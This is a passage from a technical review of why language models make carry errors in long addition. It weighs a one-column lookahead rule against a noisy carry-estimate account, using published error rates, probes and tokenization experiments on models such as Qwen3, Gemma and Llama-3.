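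These scores combine addition with tasks such as comparing fractions and counting digits, so they can't show whether carries are the problem. Neither Ni nor Bie and colleagues controlled the length of carry chains, and both studies predate the leading models of late 2026.

### Close carry errors

Bie and colleagues count a close carry error when the first wrong digit is too large by one and the next column to the right has a correct total of 9, or when the digit is too small by one and that total is 10. They give four examples:

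- **10 + 19 = 29:** Any two-digit answer that begins with 3 is a close carry error, because the units total 9.
- **11 + 19 = 30:** Any two-digit answer that begins with 2 is one, because the units total 10.
- **10 + 10 = 20:** No answer counts, because the units total 0.
- **199 + 199 = 398:** No answer counts, because the tens total 19.

Close carries and misaligned operands together account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Close carries are the larger group for Claude and misalignment for the other two.

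Because the total includes any incoming carry, four kinds of column can lead to a close carry error, and the one-column rule predicts mistakes at only two of them:

| Digits add to | Incoming carry | Total | Share of columns (%) | Does one column of lookahead settle the carry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | Yes, 8 never produces a carry |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 | No |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 5 | No |
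| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 | Yes, 10 always produces a carry |

The shares apply to long random numbers. The first two examples above, 10 + 19 and 11 + 19, also fall outside the rule. Nothing can carry into the units column, so a model that recognizes that column does not need to guess.

Bie and colleagues don't separate the four cases, so their counts can't confirm the rule. Errors in the rows for 8 and 10 would be evidence against the rule and would fit the noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues propose.

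The number of mistakes is more informative. Under the formula above, a model with L = 1 would average at most 21 percent accuracy on sums of 1 to 100 digits, so six such models would get at least 47,000 of their 60,000 answers wrong. Bie and colleagues found 17,971 mistakes that fit either misalignment or a close carry. These two kinds make up at least 55.6 percent of every model's mistakes, so the six models without a code tool made at most about 32,000 mistakes.

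So a strict one-column lookahead can't describe all six models. It could still describe some of them, since the published totals aren't broken down by model. Claude Opus 4.1 and the two GPT models also use tokens of up to three digits, so they have to predict a carry from a later token less often. Some models may also have reasoned before printing the answer.

### Whether the errors are independent

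Bie and colleagues also asked whether a mistake at one close carry is related to what happens at the others. They propose a simple model in which the language model writes from left to right and gets every digit right until it reaches a close carry, where it makes an error with a fixed probability p. If it makes no error there, it continues to the next close carry, where the probability of an error is again p. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability (1 − p)^n.

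To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They kept only the answers that were correct or contained a close carry error, and chose p for each model to match its error rate on these sums. If a model solved half of them, for example, p would be 4.5 percent, because 0.955^15 is about 0.5.

The explanation has to be tested on where the first error falls, since p was chosen to match the overall error rate. If the errors are independent, a model should get exactly i close carries right before its first mistake with probability p(1 − p)^i. The results were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which Bie and colleagues link to a general improvement in accuracy on the lowest digits.

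Independent errors are compatible with the one-column rule, but they aren't evidence for it. In random numbers, columns that add to 9 are scattered among the other close carries. A model that was right half the time at those columns and made no other mistakes would therefore produce nearly the same pattern as independent errors, with p at about 26 percent. It would solve only about 1 percent of sums with 15 close carries. But a model that was slightly unreliable at all four kinds of close carry would also fit, with a different p.

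The improvement at the last close carry is also inconclusive, because the rule predicts some improvement there. In about a fifth of these sums, the last close carry is in the units column, where even a one-column lookahead is enough.

The independence model and limited lookahead make different predictions about long carry chains. When a carry passes through ten columns that add to 9, each column totals 10 with the incoming carry, giving ten close carries in a row. If errors are independent and occur with probability p at each close carry, the chance of getting all ten right is (1 − p)^10, and it falls as the chain grows. If a model with limited lookahead guesses once and then stays consistent, its chance of getting the chain right is the same at any length. The 15-carry test can't distinguish these predictions, because a random 75-digit sum has an average of only 0.7 runs of two or more columns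 that add to 9.

### Studies that measure carry chains

Some older studies sorted errors by the number of carries. Under the one-column rule, that number is a poor measure of difficulty, which depends instead on how many columns add to 9. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports no clear relationship between accuracy and the number of carries, which is roughly what the rule would predict.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) comes closer to measuring carry chains. When small, specially trained transformers added 20-digit numbers, almost all failures occurred in sums with at least two consecutive carries, and longer sequences of carries had no further effect. This resembles the single drop that a short lookahead predicts. However, consecutive carries can also come from neighbouring columns that each carry on their own, such as two that each add to 13. Fewer than 2 percent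 of random 20-digit sums lack consecutive carries, so the concentration of failures in sums that have them may be weak evidence about their cause.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums built to have particular carry patterns. In November 2026, the final version averaged 100 percent accuracy on two-digit operands, 82 percent on four-digit and 70 percent on six-digit, with each chain length weighted equally. At a fixed operand length, accuracy didn't fall steadily as chains grew, and some sums with long chains were easier than more varied sums with shorter chains.

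That is evidence against a risk of error that grows steadily along the chain, but the test has weaknesses. It combines direct answers with answers that follow written reasoning. Only 98 of the 128 sums at each length are distinct, and random four- or six-digit sums would almost never coincide, so the specially built groups must contain repeats. One of the long-chain sums, 9999 + 1, also appears in the model's public training data, so the model could produce the answer without tracing the carry.

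Kim and No controlled chain length most cleanly, by keeping every operand at 32 digits. They studied very small masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. Such a model normally fills in the digit it is most confident about first. Kim and No used standard training and two methods that favour confident predictions, PUMA and PAPL. The table gives the percentage of whole answers each model got right in May 2026.

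| Columns in the longest run of 9s | Standard | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sums | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| At least 4 | 99.8 | 86.8 | 91.4 |
| At least 12 | 99.6 | 86.4 | 61.8 |
| At least 20 | 98.4 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| At least 24 | 99.4 | 86.8 | 25.4 |
| At least 28 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 2.6 |

All three models look almost perfect on random sums. As carry chains get longer, PUMA's accuracy drops once and then stays roughly level, as limited lookahead would predict, while PAPL's keeps falling. When Kim and No made the models write the answer from the units digit leftward, PUMA made no errors. PAPL did almost as badly as before, so predicting distant carries wasn't its main difficulty.

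PUMA's mistakes come from a fixed rule for guessing carries. In 751 cases, it filled in the digit at the head of a chain before any digit of the chain itself, as a left-to-right model must. Each time, it guessed that a carry was coming in if the head column's own digits added to 10 or more, and that none was if they added to 8 or less, although those digits have no bearing on the incoming carry. The guess was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310.

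Kim and No also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained on ordinary text and about as large as Mistral-7B. On 200 sums with 28-column carry chains, it got 8.5 percent wrong when it chose the order in which to fill in the digits, and none wrong when it started from the units. A model that had to guess the carry at the head of each chain would get about half of the sums wrong. LLaDA can avoid many of these guesses by filling in the lower digits first, which a model that writes from left to right can't do.

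## A rival account: a continuous carry estimate with noise

Under the one-column rule, a language model uses only the next column to the right to work out the carry. Wen and colleagues propose that it instead combines all the columns to the right into one continuous estimate, then rounds that down to a whole number to get the carry. They call this the noisy quantization model, where quantization is the rounding step and errors occur because the estimate is imprecise.

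### Carry potential

The number that the language model estimates is the carry potential, Φ. For a given column, it is everything to the right, expressed as a fraction of that column's unit:

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1,000 + …

Here t₁ is the column sum of the next column to the right, t₂ is that of the column after it, and so on.

Wen and colleagues use the example 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Its whole part, 1, is the true carry. The hundreds digits add to 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of the answer, 651. A quicker way to get 1.51 is to drop the hundreds digits, add what is left (23 + 92 + 36 = 151), and divide by 100.

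For 147 + 255, the last two digits give 47 + 55 = 102, so Φ is 1.02 and the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, Φ is 0.99 and the carry is 0. Because the two values of Φ are so close, a model that estimated Φ slightly too low in the first sum, or slightly too high in the second, would begin its answer with the wrong digit.

### From noise to an error rate

Wen and colleagues assume that the language model's estimate is Φ + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model rounds the estimate down. Let d be the fractional part of Φ, which is 0.02 for 147 + 255. The estimate can then give the wrong carry in two ways:

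- **Too low:** The noise is below −d, so the estimate falls under the whole number. This has probability Q(d/σ), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z.
- **Too high:** The noise is at least 1 − d, so the estimate reaches the next whole number. This has probability Q((1 − d)/σ).

The two can't happen together, so the error rate is their sum:

error = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

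Suppose σ is 0.05. For 147 + 255, the first term is Q(0.4), or 34 percent, and the second is practically zero, so the model should begin the answer with 3 instead of 4 about a third of the time. For 123 + 392 + 136, the nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away, so the model should practically never get the carry wrong. The error rate is highest, at 50 percent, when Φ is exactly a whole number. Plotted against Φ, the error rate is high near the whole numbers and low and flat between them, a shape Wen and colleagues call a bathtub.

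Like the coin toss, the noise doesn't have to change from run to run, since Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token. It represents imprecision that differs from one sum to another. They suggest it comes partly from attention being spread thinly over a long prompt, but they don't test this.

With random digits, every fractional part is about equally likely, and averaging the formula over them gives an error rate of about 0.8σ. A σ of 0.05 thus implies that a model gets the carry wrong for about 4 percent of digits.

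### The fit to Qwen3-4B

In their main test, Wen and colleagues gave 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes one digit per token. The prompt asked for only a number and ended with the addition problem and an equals sign. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit. They chose the sums so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 were equally common at the fifth digit of the answer, where they did most of their analysis.

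They then calculated the true Φ for every digit and compared it with how often the model was off by one. Errors were most common when Φ was near a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. The best-fitting curve had a σ of about 0.05 and accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80).

However, the one-column rule also predicts a bathtub, so the shape isn't specific to noise. Under that rule, carries are undecided mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. With three operands, a model that picks the more likely carry errs only when the next column's total, including its incoming carry, ends in 9 or 0, which puts Φ within 0.1 of a whole number.

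The table compares error rates, in percent, for long random numbers. The figures for the one-column rule come from a new calculation and are averaged over the different whole numbers.

| Distance from Φ to the nearest whole number | Noise, σ = 0.05 | L = 1, coin toss | L = 1, likelier carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 49 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 44 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
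| 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The fitted curve is much too narrow for a model that picks the carry at random, but it is close to the curve for a model that looks one column ahead and picks the likelier carry. The peaks at whole numbers therefore don't show that Qwen3-4B uses any column beyond the next one.

Results for more operands are harder to reconcile with the likelier-carry version. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with more operands, and σ rose to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. The next table gives the average error rates (in percent) that these values imply, alongside the rates calculated earlier for a one-column lookahead.

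| Operands | Fitted σ | Noise | L = 1, coin toss | L = 1, likelier carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

A one-column lookahead with sensible guessing can't produce the rise. The noisy quantization model can describe it, but only with a different σ for each number of operands. The formula doesn't predict that σ grows fivefold when a problem has two more operands. Wen and colleagues suggest that additional operands dilute attention further, and they leave a systematic account to later work.

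The fitted noise also seems too small to explain all of Qwen3-4B's mistakes. If the model got 4 percent of carries wrong, it should answer about 67 percent of these sums correctly, since a typical answer has ten digits that depend on a carry. In the same paper's experiments on correcting errors, it answered only 28.1 percent correctly. That corresponds to errors in about 12 percent of digits, three times the 4 percent implied by the curve. Most of its errors are off by one, so mistakes unrelated to carries are unlikely to explain the difference.

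Predicted and actual accuracy on whole answers agree better for the larger Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues tested on three 12-digit numbers. The fitted σ was again about 0.05, which implies 61 percent accuracy, and the model got 56.3 percent. For Gemma-3-4B-IT, a σ of 0.07 implies 56 percent, but the model got 31.7 percent. The curves for these two models also fit somewhat worse, with an R² of about 0.7.

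### Evidence from the activations

Wen and colleagues calculated Φ from the operands, so the fit alone doesn't show that a model represents it. They looked for it in the activations of Qwen3-4B's last layer just before the model writes the fifth digit.

Linear probes predicted the last digit of the column sum correctly 98.6 percent of the time and the incoming carry 96.8 percent of the time. A probe trained to estimate Φ gave the right carry in 92.1 percent of cases after rounding down. But rounding discards the fractional part, which is what distinguishes this account from one in which the model stores a carry of 0, 1 or 2.

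The arrangement of the activations is more informative. Activations for columns whose digit sums share a last digit lie along a path. If that digit is 3, the path runs from cases where the model writes 3 (no carry), through cases where it writes 4 (a carry of 1), to cases where it writes 5 (a carry of 2). Wrong answers tend to fall in the gaps between these groups, and position along the path changes gradually with Φ.

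Wen and colleagues first saw this order in two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can distort distances. They then measured the distances between activations in the original 2,560 dimensions and found the same order on most of the ten paths. The exceptions were paths that cross from 9 to 0, whose groups of activations lie far apart.

A model that used only the next column could show almost the same gradual order as one that also used distant columns. With random digits, the next column alone accounts for 99 percent of the variance in Φ, because each column counts for a tenth as much as the one before it. A stricter test would keep the next column's digits fixed and check whether the activations still change with the columns beyond it.

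The steering test changed the activations directly. Wen and colleagues took two groups of correct answers in which the column's digits added to a number ending in 3. In one group the model had written 4 with a carry of 1, and in the other it had written 5 with a carry of 2. They calculated the direction from the first group's average activation to the second's, then pushed the activations for four individual sums along it until the digit changed:

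| True digit | Digit written | Φ | Approximate push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | 0.5 |

The two sums with Φ near 2 needed smaller pushes, as the noisy quantization model predicts, but the test is weak evidence for a continuous carry. The direction leads from "write 4" to "write 5" in the language model's last layer, so pushing far enough along it should turn a 4 into a 5 however the model chose the digit. The two sums near 2 were also the two the language model had got wrong, and it may assign lower probability to its wrong answers for other reasons.

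In another experiment, Wen and colleagues separated the carry from the column sum by training one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to estimate Φ. They then recalculated each digit of the answer from the two probes' outputs. This gave the right digit 86.7 percent of the time, about as often as the model itself (86.3 percent). Accuracy rose to 96.0 percent when they replaced the estimated carry with the true one, but only to 90.5 percent when they supplied the true column sum instead. They conclude that the carry is the main bottleneck.

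Much of that difference comes from digits that the model had already written correctly. Supplying the true carry repaired 69 percent of the model's wrong digits, and supplying the true column sum repaired 65 percent. But supplying the true column sum, which still left the carry to be estimated, spoiled 5.4 percent of the correct digits, compared with 1.0 percent when the true carry was supplied. The experiment therefore shows that Φ is harder to read from the activations than the column sum is. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original errors, because a model with a short lookahead would also have an unreliable carry.

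Column sums aren't always reliable either. A more powerful probe recovered the full column sum correctly in 89.4 percent of cases when half of the model's answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues accept that a minority of errors may come from adding the column's own digits incorrectly. These errors are scattered in their maps and don't follow the paths.

They have also not identified the circuit that calculates Φ. Their probes find little information about the current digit before layer 24 of 36, where the column sum and the carry become readable together. Carry information tends to appear first in the attention layers' output. This suggests roughly where the calculation happens, but not how much weight it gives to each column.

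### Noise as a soft limit on lookahead

A language model that estimated Φ with noise would behave much like one with a limited lookahead, because distant columns would hardly affect its answer even though it used all of them. If σ is 0.05, raising a digit in the next column to the right by one raises Φ by 0.1, which is twice σ. The same change one column further right raises Φ by 0.01, a fifth of σ, and in the column after that it raises Φ by only 0.001, a fiftieth of σ.

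The table shows the effect for the four sums used earlier to compare lookahead depths. It gives the percentage of first digits that a model would get right. The last column uses a σ ten times smaller.

| Sum | Φ | L = 1, coin toss | L = 2, coin toss | Noise, σ = 0.05 | Noise, σ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,122 + 25,133 | 1.2255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 14,712 + 25,513 | 1.0225 | 50 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
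| 14,472 + 25,553 | 1.0025 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| 14,447 + 25,555 | 1.0002 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 |

Accuracy drops to 50 percent all at once with a fixed lookahead, but over two or three columns with a noisy carry estimate. Dividing σ by ten shifts the decline one column to the right, much as adding a column of lookahead does.

Average accuracy can't easily distinguish the two accounts. In sums of two numbers, a continuous estimate with a σ of 0.05 would get 4.0 percent of leading digits wrong. A one-column lookahead would get 5.0 percent wrong if it resolved uncertain carries by coin toss, and 4.5 percent if it chose the likelier carry.

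Long carry chains don't separate the two accounts well either. If several columns in a row add to 9, Φ is so close to a whole number that a noisy estimate of it predicts the carry little better than chance. The most useful sums are those in which the carry is decided one or two columns away.

### Comparison with the two-operand tests

Baeumel and colleagues have two sets of such sums, DS3 and DS5. The tens digits add to 9 in both, but the units digits produce a carry only in DS3. Φ for the hundreds column is therefore between 1.00 and 1.08 in DS3 and between 0.90 and 0.99 in DS5.

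If the units digits are otherwise random, the noise formula gives an expected accuracy for each set. For DS3 with σ = 0.05, for example, a fifth of the sums have units that add to exactly 10. These have Φ = 1.00, and the model gets half of them wrong. At the other end, units that add to 18 give Φ = 1.08 and an error rate of 5 percent. Averaging over all the possible units digits gives the following:

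| | DS3 | DS5 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1, coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise, σ = 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Noise, σ = 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.80 |

With σ = 0.05, the formula predicts both of Gemma-2-2B's results to within about a percentage point, without being adjusted to fit these data. It also explains why the model does better than a coin toss on both sets. With a one-column lookahead, no guess rule can do better than a coin toss on both.

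The agreement is probably partly luck. Wen and colleagues fitted σ to Qwen3 models adding three much longer numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same value for Gemma-2-2B. If noise grows with the number of operands, as they found, σ should be smaller for two operands than for three. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B that Sun and colleagues tested got about 1 percent of its two-operand sums wrong, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.013.

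The noise also does not account for all of Gemma-2-2B's errors. On the general test of two-operand sums, a σ of 0.05 predicts that about 4 percent of leading digits will be wrong, but the model got 7.8 percent wrong without an example in the prompt.

The other two models, Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, fit less well. Symmetric noise should make DS3 harder than DS5, because some DS3 sums lie exactly on the boundary and no DS5 sums do, but both models did better on DS3. For Mistral, the best-fitting σ is about 0.045, which predicts accuracies of 0.70 on DS3 and 0.78 on DS5. If those predictions were right, results as far from them as Mistral's would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

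For Gemma-2-9B, no value of σ alone fits both results, because one small enough to give 0.90 on DS3 would give nearly 1.00 on DS5. The formula can match both if the model also overestimates Φ by about 0.013 on average and σ is about 0.017, but a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit two results even if it is wrong.

The tens digit of the answer is a more serious problem for the assumption of constant noise. The carry into the tens depends only on the units, so Φ there is a tenth of the units sum. When the units add to exactly 10, Φ is 1.0, and the formula predicts that a model will miss the carry half the time. In DS2, the units carry but the tens do not. If the digits are otherwise random, the units should add to 10 in about 20 of its 100 sums, so the formula predicts about ten wrong tens digits.

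Mistral got every answer in DS2 right, and Gemma-2-9B got 99 right. Gemma-2-2B made seven mistakes, but four of those answers already had a wrong leading digit. These models evidently calculate a carry from a single column with much less noise than the formula allows.

The formula is even less plausible for the units digit, where Φ is always 0. Read literally, it implies that the model would subtract a carry half the time. Wen and colleagues report that errors at the first and last digits don't follow the same pattern as those in the middle, and they attribute the difference at the last digit to stricter constraints there. A workable version of the formula would need noise that depends on how many columns lie to the right.

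### Multiplication

If models generally estimated carries this way, the same pattern might appear in other kinds of arithmetic. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) looked for it in multiplication in *Close enough?*. They gave several small open models 16,991 problems, including every product of two two-digit numbers, and asked for direct answers.

The formula did not fit the data. For Qwen3.5-2B on the two-digit problems, the best fit had a σ of 0.13 and an R² of −1.74. A negative R² means the curve fits worse than a flat line at the average error rate.

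Carries in multiplication are much larger than in addition. In 99 × 99, the units column contains one product of 9 × 9 and the tens column contains two, which add to 162, so the carry potential for the hundreds is about 17. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this wide range and the need to calculate several products before adding them may hide any bathtub pattern.

The errors were also different. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote across all the problems, 92.7 percent had the same parity as the correct digit. Chance would produce about 44 percent. An off-by-one error always changes the parity, so at most 7.3 percent of these errors can be off by one.

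By contrast, 64 percent of errors in the ten-thousands column and 85 percent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one. The even-odd pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it may be specific to Qwen.

This result limits the scope of the noisy quantization model but doesn't refute it for addition. A model can have trouble computing products, which addition doesn't require. Bolton and colleagues also counted every wrong digit in each answer, while Wen and colleagues counted only the first.

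A model trained specifically for multiplication can represent carries in a graded way. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. The best model with a space between the digits got 89 percent of answers right, compared with 1 percent for the model without spaces.

In the successful model, the activations at the space before a digit form a ring, and position on the ring corresponds to the incoming carry, which can be as large as 30. For one middle digit, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the activation at that space with one from a problem with a different carry. The digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84 percent of cases. The model's remaining errors were almost all off by one.

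Neighbouring carries lie next to each other on the ring, so a small error in position could produce an off-by-one digit. Satariyan and colleagues note that the model also arranges the digits in a circle, where a small error would have the same effect. They found a code for the whole-number carry but did not test for the fractional part that Φ adds.

### Sums that would separate the accounts

Two kinds of two-operand sum would distinguish a noisy estimate from a one-column lookahead. In the first, the tens digits alone determine the carry, but the total is close to the threshold for carrying. In the second, the tens digits add to 9 and the units vary. The table gives the predicted percentage of wrong leading digits, assuming noise with σ = 0.05.

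| Sum | Tens add to | Units add to | Φ | L = 1, coin toss | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 + 261 = 403 | 10 | 3 | 1.03 | 0 | 27 |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 18 | 0.98 | 0 | 34 |
| 251 + 140 = 391 | 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 50 | 4 |
| 256 + 143 = 399 | 9 | 9 | 0.99 | 50 | 42 |
| 256 + 144 = 400 | 9 | 10 | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 259 + 149 = 408 | 9 | 18 | 1.08 | 50 | 5 |

The last four sums have the same hundreds and tens digits, so a model that ignored the units would be equally likely to carry in each of them. A model with a noisy estimate would almost never carry in 251 + 140, almost always carry in 259 + 149, and be less consistent on the sums in between.

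Noise is compatible with the near-perfect scores on DS4. The set contains some sums of the first kind, but most of its sums are far from the boundary. Even among the 20 or so whose tens add to exactly 10, the units usually move Φ some distance above 1. With σ = 0.05, the formula predicts only two or three mistakes in the whole set, and Gemma-2-2B made one.

DS2 contains the corresponding sums with tens digits that add to 8, for which the formula predicts about two wrong leading digits. Gemma-2-2B made four such mistakes, while Mistral made none in either set. At the σ that fits Mistral best, a perfect score on both sets would happen about one time in 20, so these results slightly favour the one-column rule for Mistral and favour neither account for Gemma-2-2B.

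One mistake that Wen and colleagues print as an example doesn't fit the one-column rule. Asked for 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401, the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions, where it wrote 9 instead of 8. The digits in the column to its right, 6, 0 and 1, add to 7. With three operands that column can't receive more than 2, so it can't send a carry. The carry potential is 0.899, close enough to 1 for a noisy estimate to go wrong about 2 percent of the time. One example can't show how common such errors are, and Bie and colleagues don't separate them out in their counts of close carries.

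Existing data may be enough to test whether errors become rarer as the sum of the units digits moves away from 9 and 10. Baeumel and colleagues' general test should include about 500 two-operand additions whose tens digits add to 9, if it has the full 5,000 problems. Researchers could sort the models' answers to these additions by the sum of the units digits and compare error rates.

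## Tokenization as a competing explanation

Some addition errors may come from how a tokenizer splits numbers rather than from limited carry lookahead. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Multi-digit tokens could cause errors by misaligning digits of the same place value across the numbers being added, or by requiring a model to compute up to three digits of the answer in one step.

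### Digits out of line

The table shows 8302080 + 3529456 with the digits grouped from the left, as in the Llama-3 and GPT tokenizers, and from the right, as commas group them. The example comes from *Tokenization counts*, by Singh and Strouse.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second operand | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

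When digits are grouped from the right, each token of the answer covers the same columns as the operand tokens above it. Grouping from the left shifts the answer's tokens by one place because the answer has an extra digit. Its last token, 36, therefore depends on both the final 0 and 6 of the operands and the 8 and 5 that end the preceding tokens.

Operands of different lengths are also misaligned with each other. In 1234567 + 12345, both numbers begin with the token 123, which stands for 1,230,000 in the first and 12,300 in the second. *IGC* (2025) points out that Llama 3.1 8B has to know the length of the whole number to tell which token holds a given column, and that this makes the task harder to learn.

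Singh and Strouse measured the effect of digit grouping on sums of two 7- to 9-digit numbers, using the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eight solved examples in each prompt. Adding commas to the numbers forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

In GPT-3.5, other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, which suggests that commas don't help just because they are common in training data. Commas also add tokens, which give a model more steps of computation, but accuracy didn't recover when Singh and Strouse added tokens without changing the grouping.

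A larger test of 1,300 sums showed where GPT-3.5 made its mistakes. When the answer had no more digits than the longer operand, the model did about as well without commas as with them. When the answer had an extra digit, its accuracy without commas was only 8.25 percent. Apart from a few invalid replies, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 that begins 315. It belongs to the same column as the last digits of 830 and 352, while the rest of its token comes from the next pair of operand tokens. A short lookahead would make this digit wrong by one. But GPT-3.5's errors varied widely in size, and its probability was spread almost evenly across all ten digits.

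The remaining errors look more like misjudged carries. With commas, GPT-3.5 got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of these, it wrote a digit that was off by one, always at the end of a token, where a carry can arrive from digits the model hasn't written yet. The correct token was the model's second most likely output each time.

However, these errors are too rare to come from a one-column lookahead. An answer of 7 to 9 digits has two boundaries between tokens. If the model used only the first column beyond each boundary, the carry would be undecided 10 percent of the time, with the two possibilities about equally likely. At least 9 or 10 percent of answers would then be wrong, but with commas GPT-3.5 got less than 2 percent wrong.

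Later GPT-3.5 versions were just as sensitive to grouping. The effect was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming it.

Other researchers have found the same effect in open models. In Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, grouping digits from the right raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on addition from 69.9 to 79.1 percent without retraining. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 36.5 to 70.2 percent on additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers.

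Hugging Face also trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on the same data with different tokenizers. On three-digit problems covering the four basic operations, the model with single-digit tokens got 26 percent right. The models with three-digit tokens got 11 percent right when digits were grouped from the right and 7 percent when they were grouped from the left. However, changing the tokenizer can make a model worse at other tasks. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compares three alternatives to standard tokenization, including controlled grouping of digits, and finds that none offers a better balance between arithmetic and general language ability.

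### Three digits in one step

A model that writes 402 as one token has to get all three digits right together. If it writes 302 instead, the training signal marks the whole token as wrong without indicating which digit caused the error. A model that writes one digit at a time gets a separate signal for each digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that this difference changes what the model learns.

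They tested this by training small transformers on three-digit addition, choosing the tokenization of the operands and the answer separately. All numbers were written with the units digit first, so no model had to predict a carry. The models that wrote the answer one digit per token learned quickly and reliably, and those that wrote it as a single token did not. The next table gives the average accuracy of the five best versions of each model.

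| Operand tokens | Answer tokens | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6 |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the answer's tokens matter most. Their training curves support this, but among the best versions, the only combination that did badly used whole-number tokens for both the operands and the answer. The operands' tokens also affected Singh and Strouse's results. GPT-3.5 improved less when it received a problem without commas and answered with them than when it first repeated the problem with commas.

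The small models also help to interpret the earlier probes of Mistral and Gemma-2, which could barely read the units digit while the model was writing the hundreds digit. In the small models that wrote one digit at a time, probes at the equals sign could read only the first digit to be written. Those models didn't need to look ahead at all. A probe can therefore fail to read later digits only because the model doesn't have to write them yet, so this failure is weak evidence of a short lookahead.

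Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at once, does better on three-digit sums than the models that write one digit at a time. This is evidence against writing three digits at once being a major source of error in large models. In the tests by Baeumel and colleagues, Llama-3-8B got the leading digit right in every sum of DS3 and DS5, the two sets in which the tens add to 9. A model that ignored the units could not do that. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also reports about 99 percent accuracy on sums with three-digit answers. The one-column rule therefore fails for carries within one of Llama-3's tokens.

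Multi-digit tokens may help a model learn these carries. With random digits, the units produce a carry in 45 percent of sums. That carry always changes the tens digit, and therefore the correct three-digit token, but it changes the hundreds digit in only 4.5 percent of sums. A model with single-digit tokens therefore gets far less training in using the units to predict the hundreds digit. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require two models that differed only in their tokenizers.

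### Carries between tokens

Baeumel and colleagues designed another test in which Llama-3 had to predict a carry from a later token. They used pairs of six-digit numbers with six-digit answers, so every number filled two tokens and all the tokens lined up. There were three sets of 100 sums:

- **DS6:** No column carries or adds to 9. Example: 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748.
- **DS7:** The hundreds add to 10 or more and carry into the thousands. Example: 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156.
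- **DS8:** The tens carry, the hundreds add to 9, and the carry passes through to the thousands. Example: 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016.

If Llama-3 looks one column beyond the token it is writing, only DS8 should be difficult, and the errors should fall on the thousands digit. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on that digit did drop sharply in DS8. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that models use the one-column rule regardless of tokenization and size. They report these figures for the larger Llama-3-70B, in percent of digits right:

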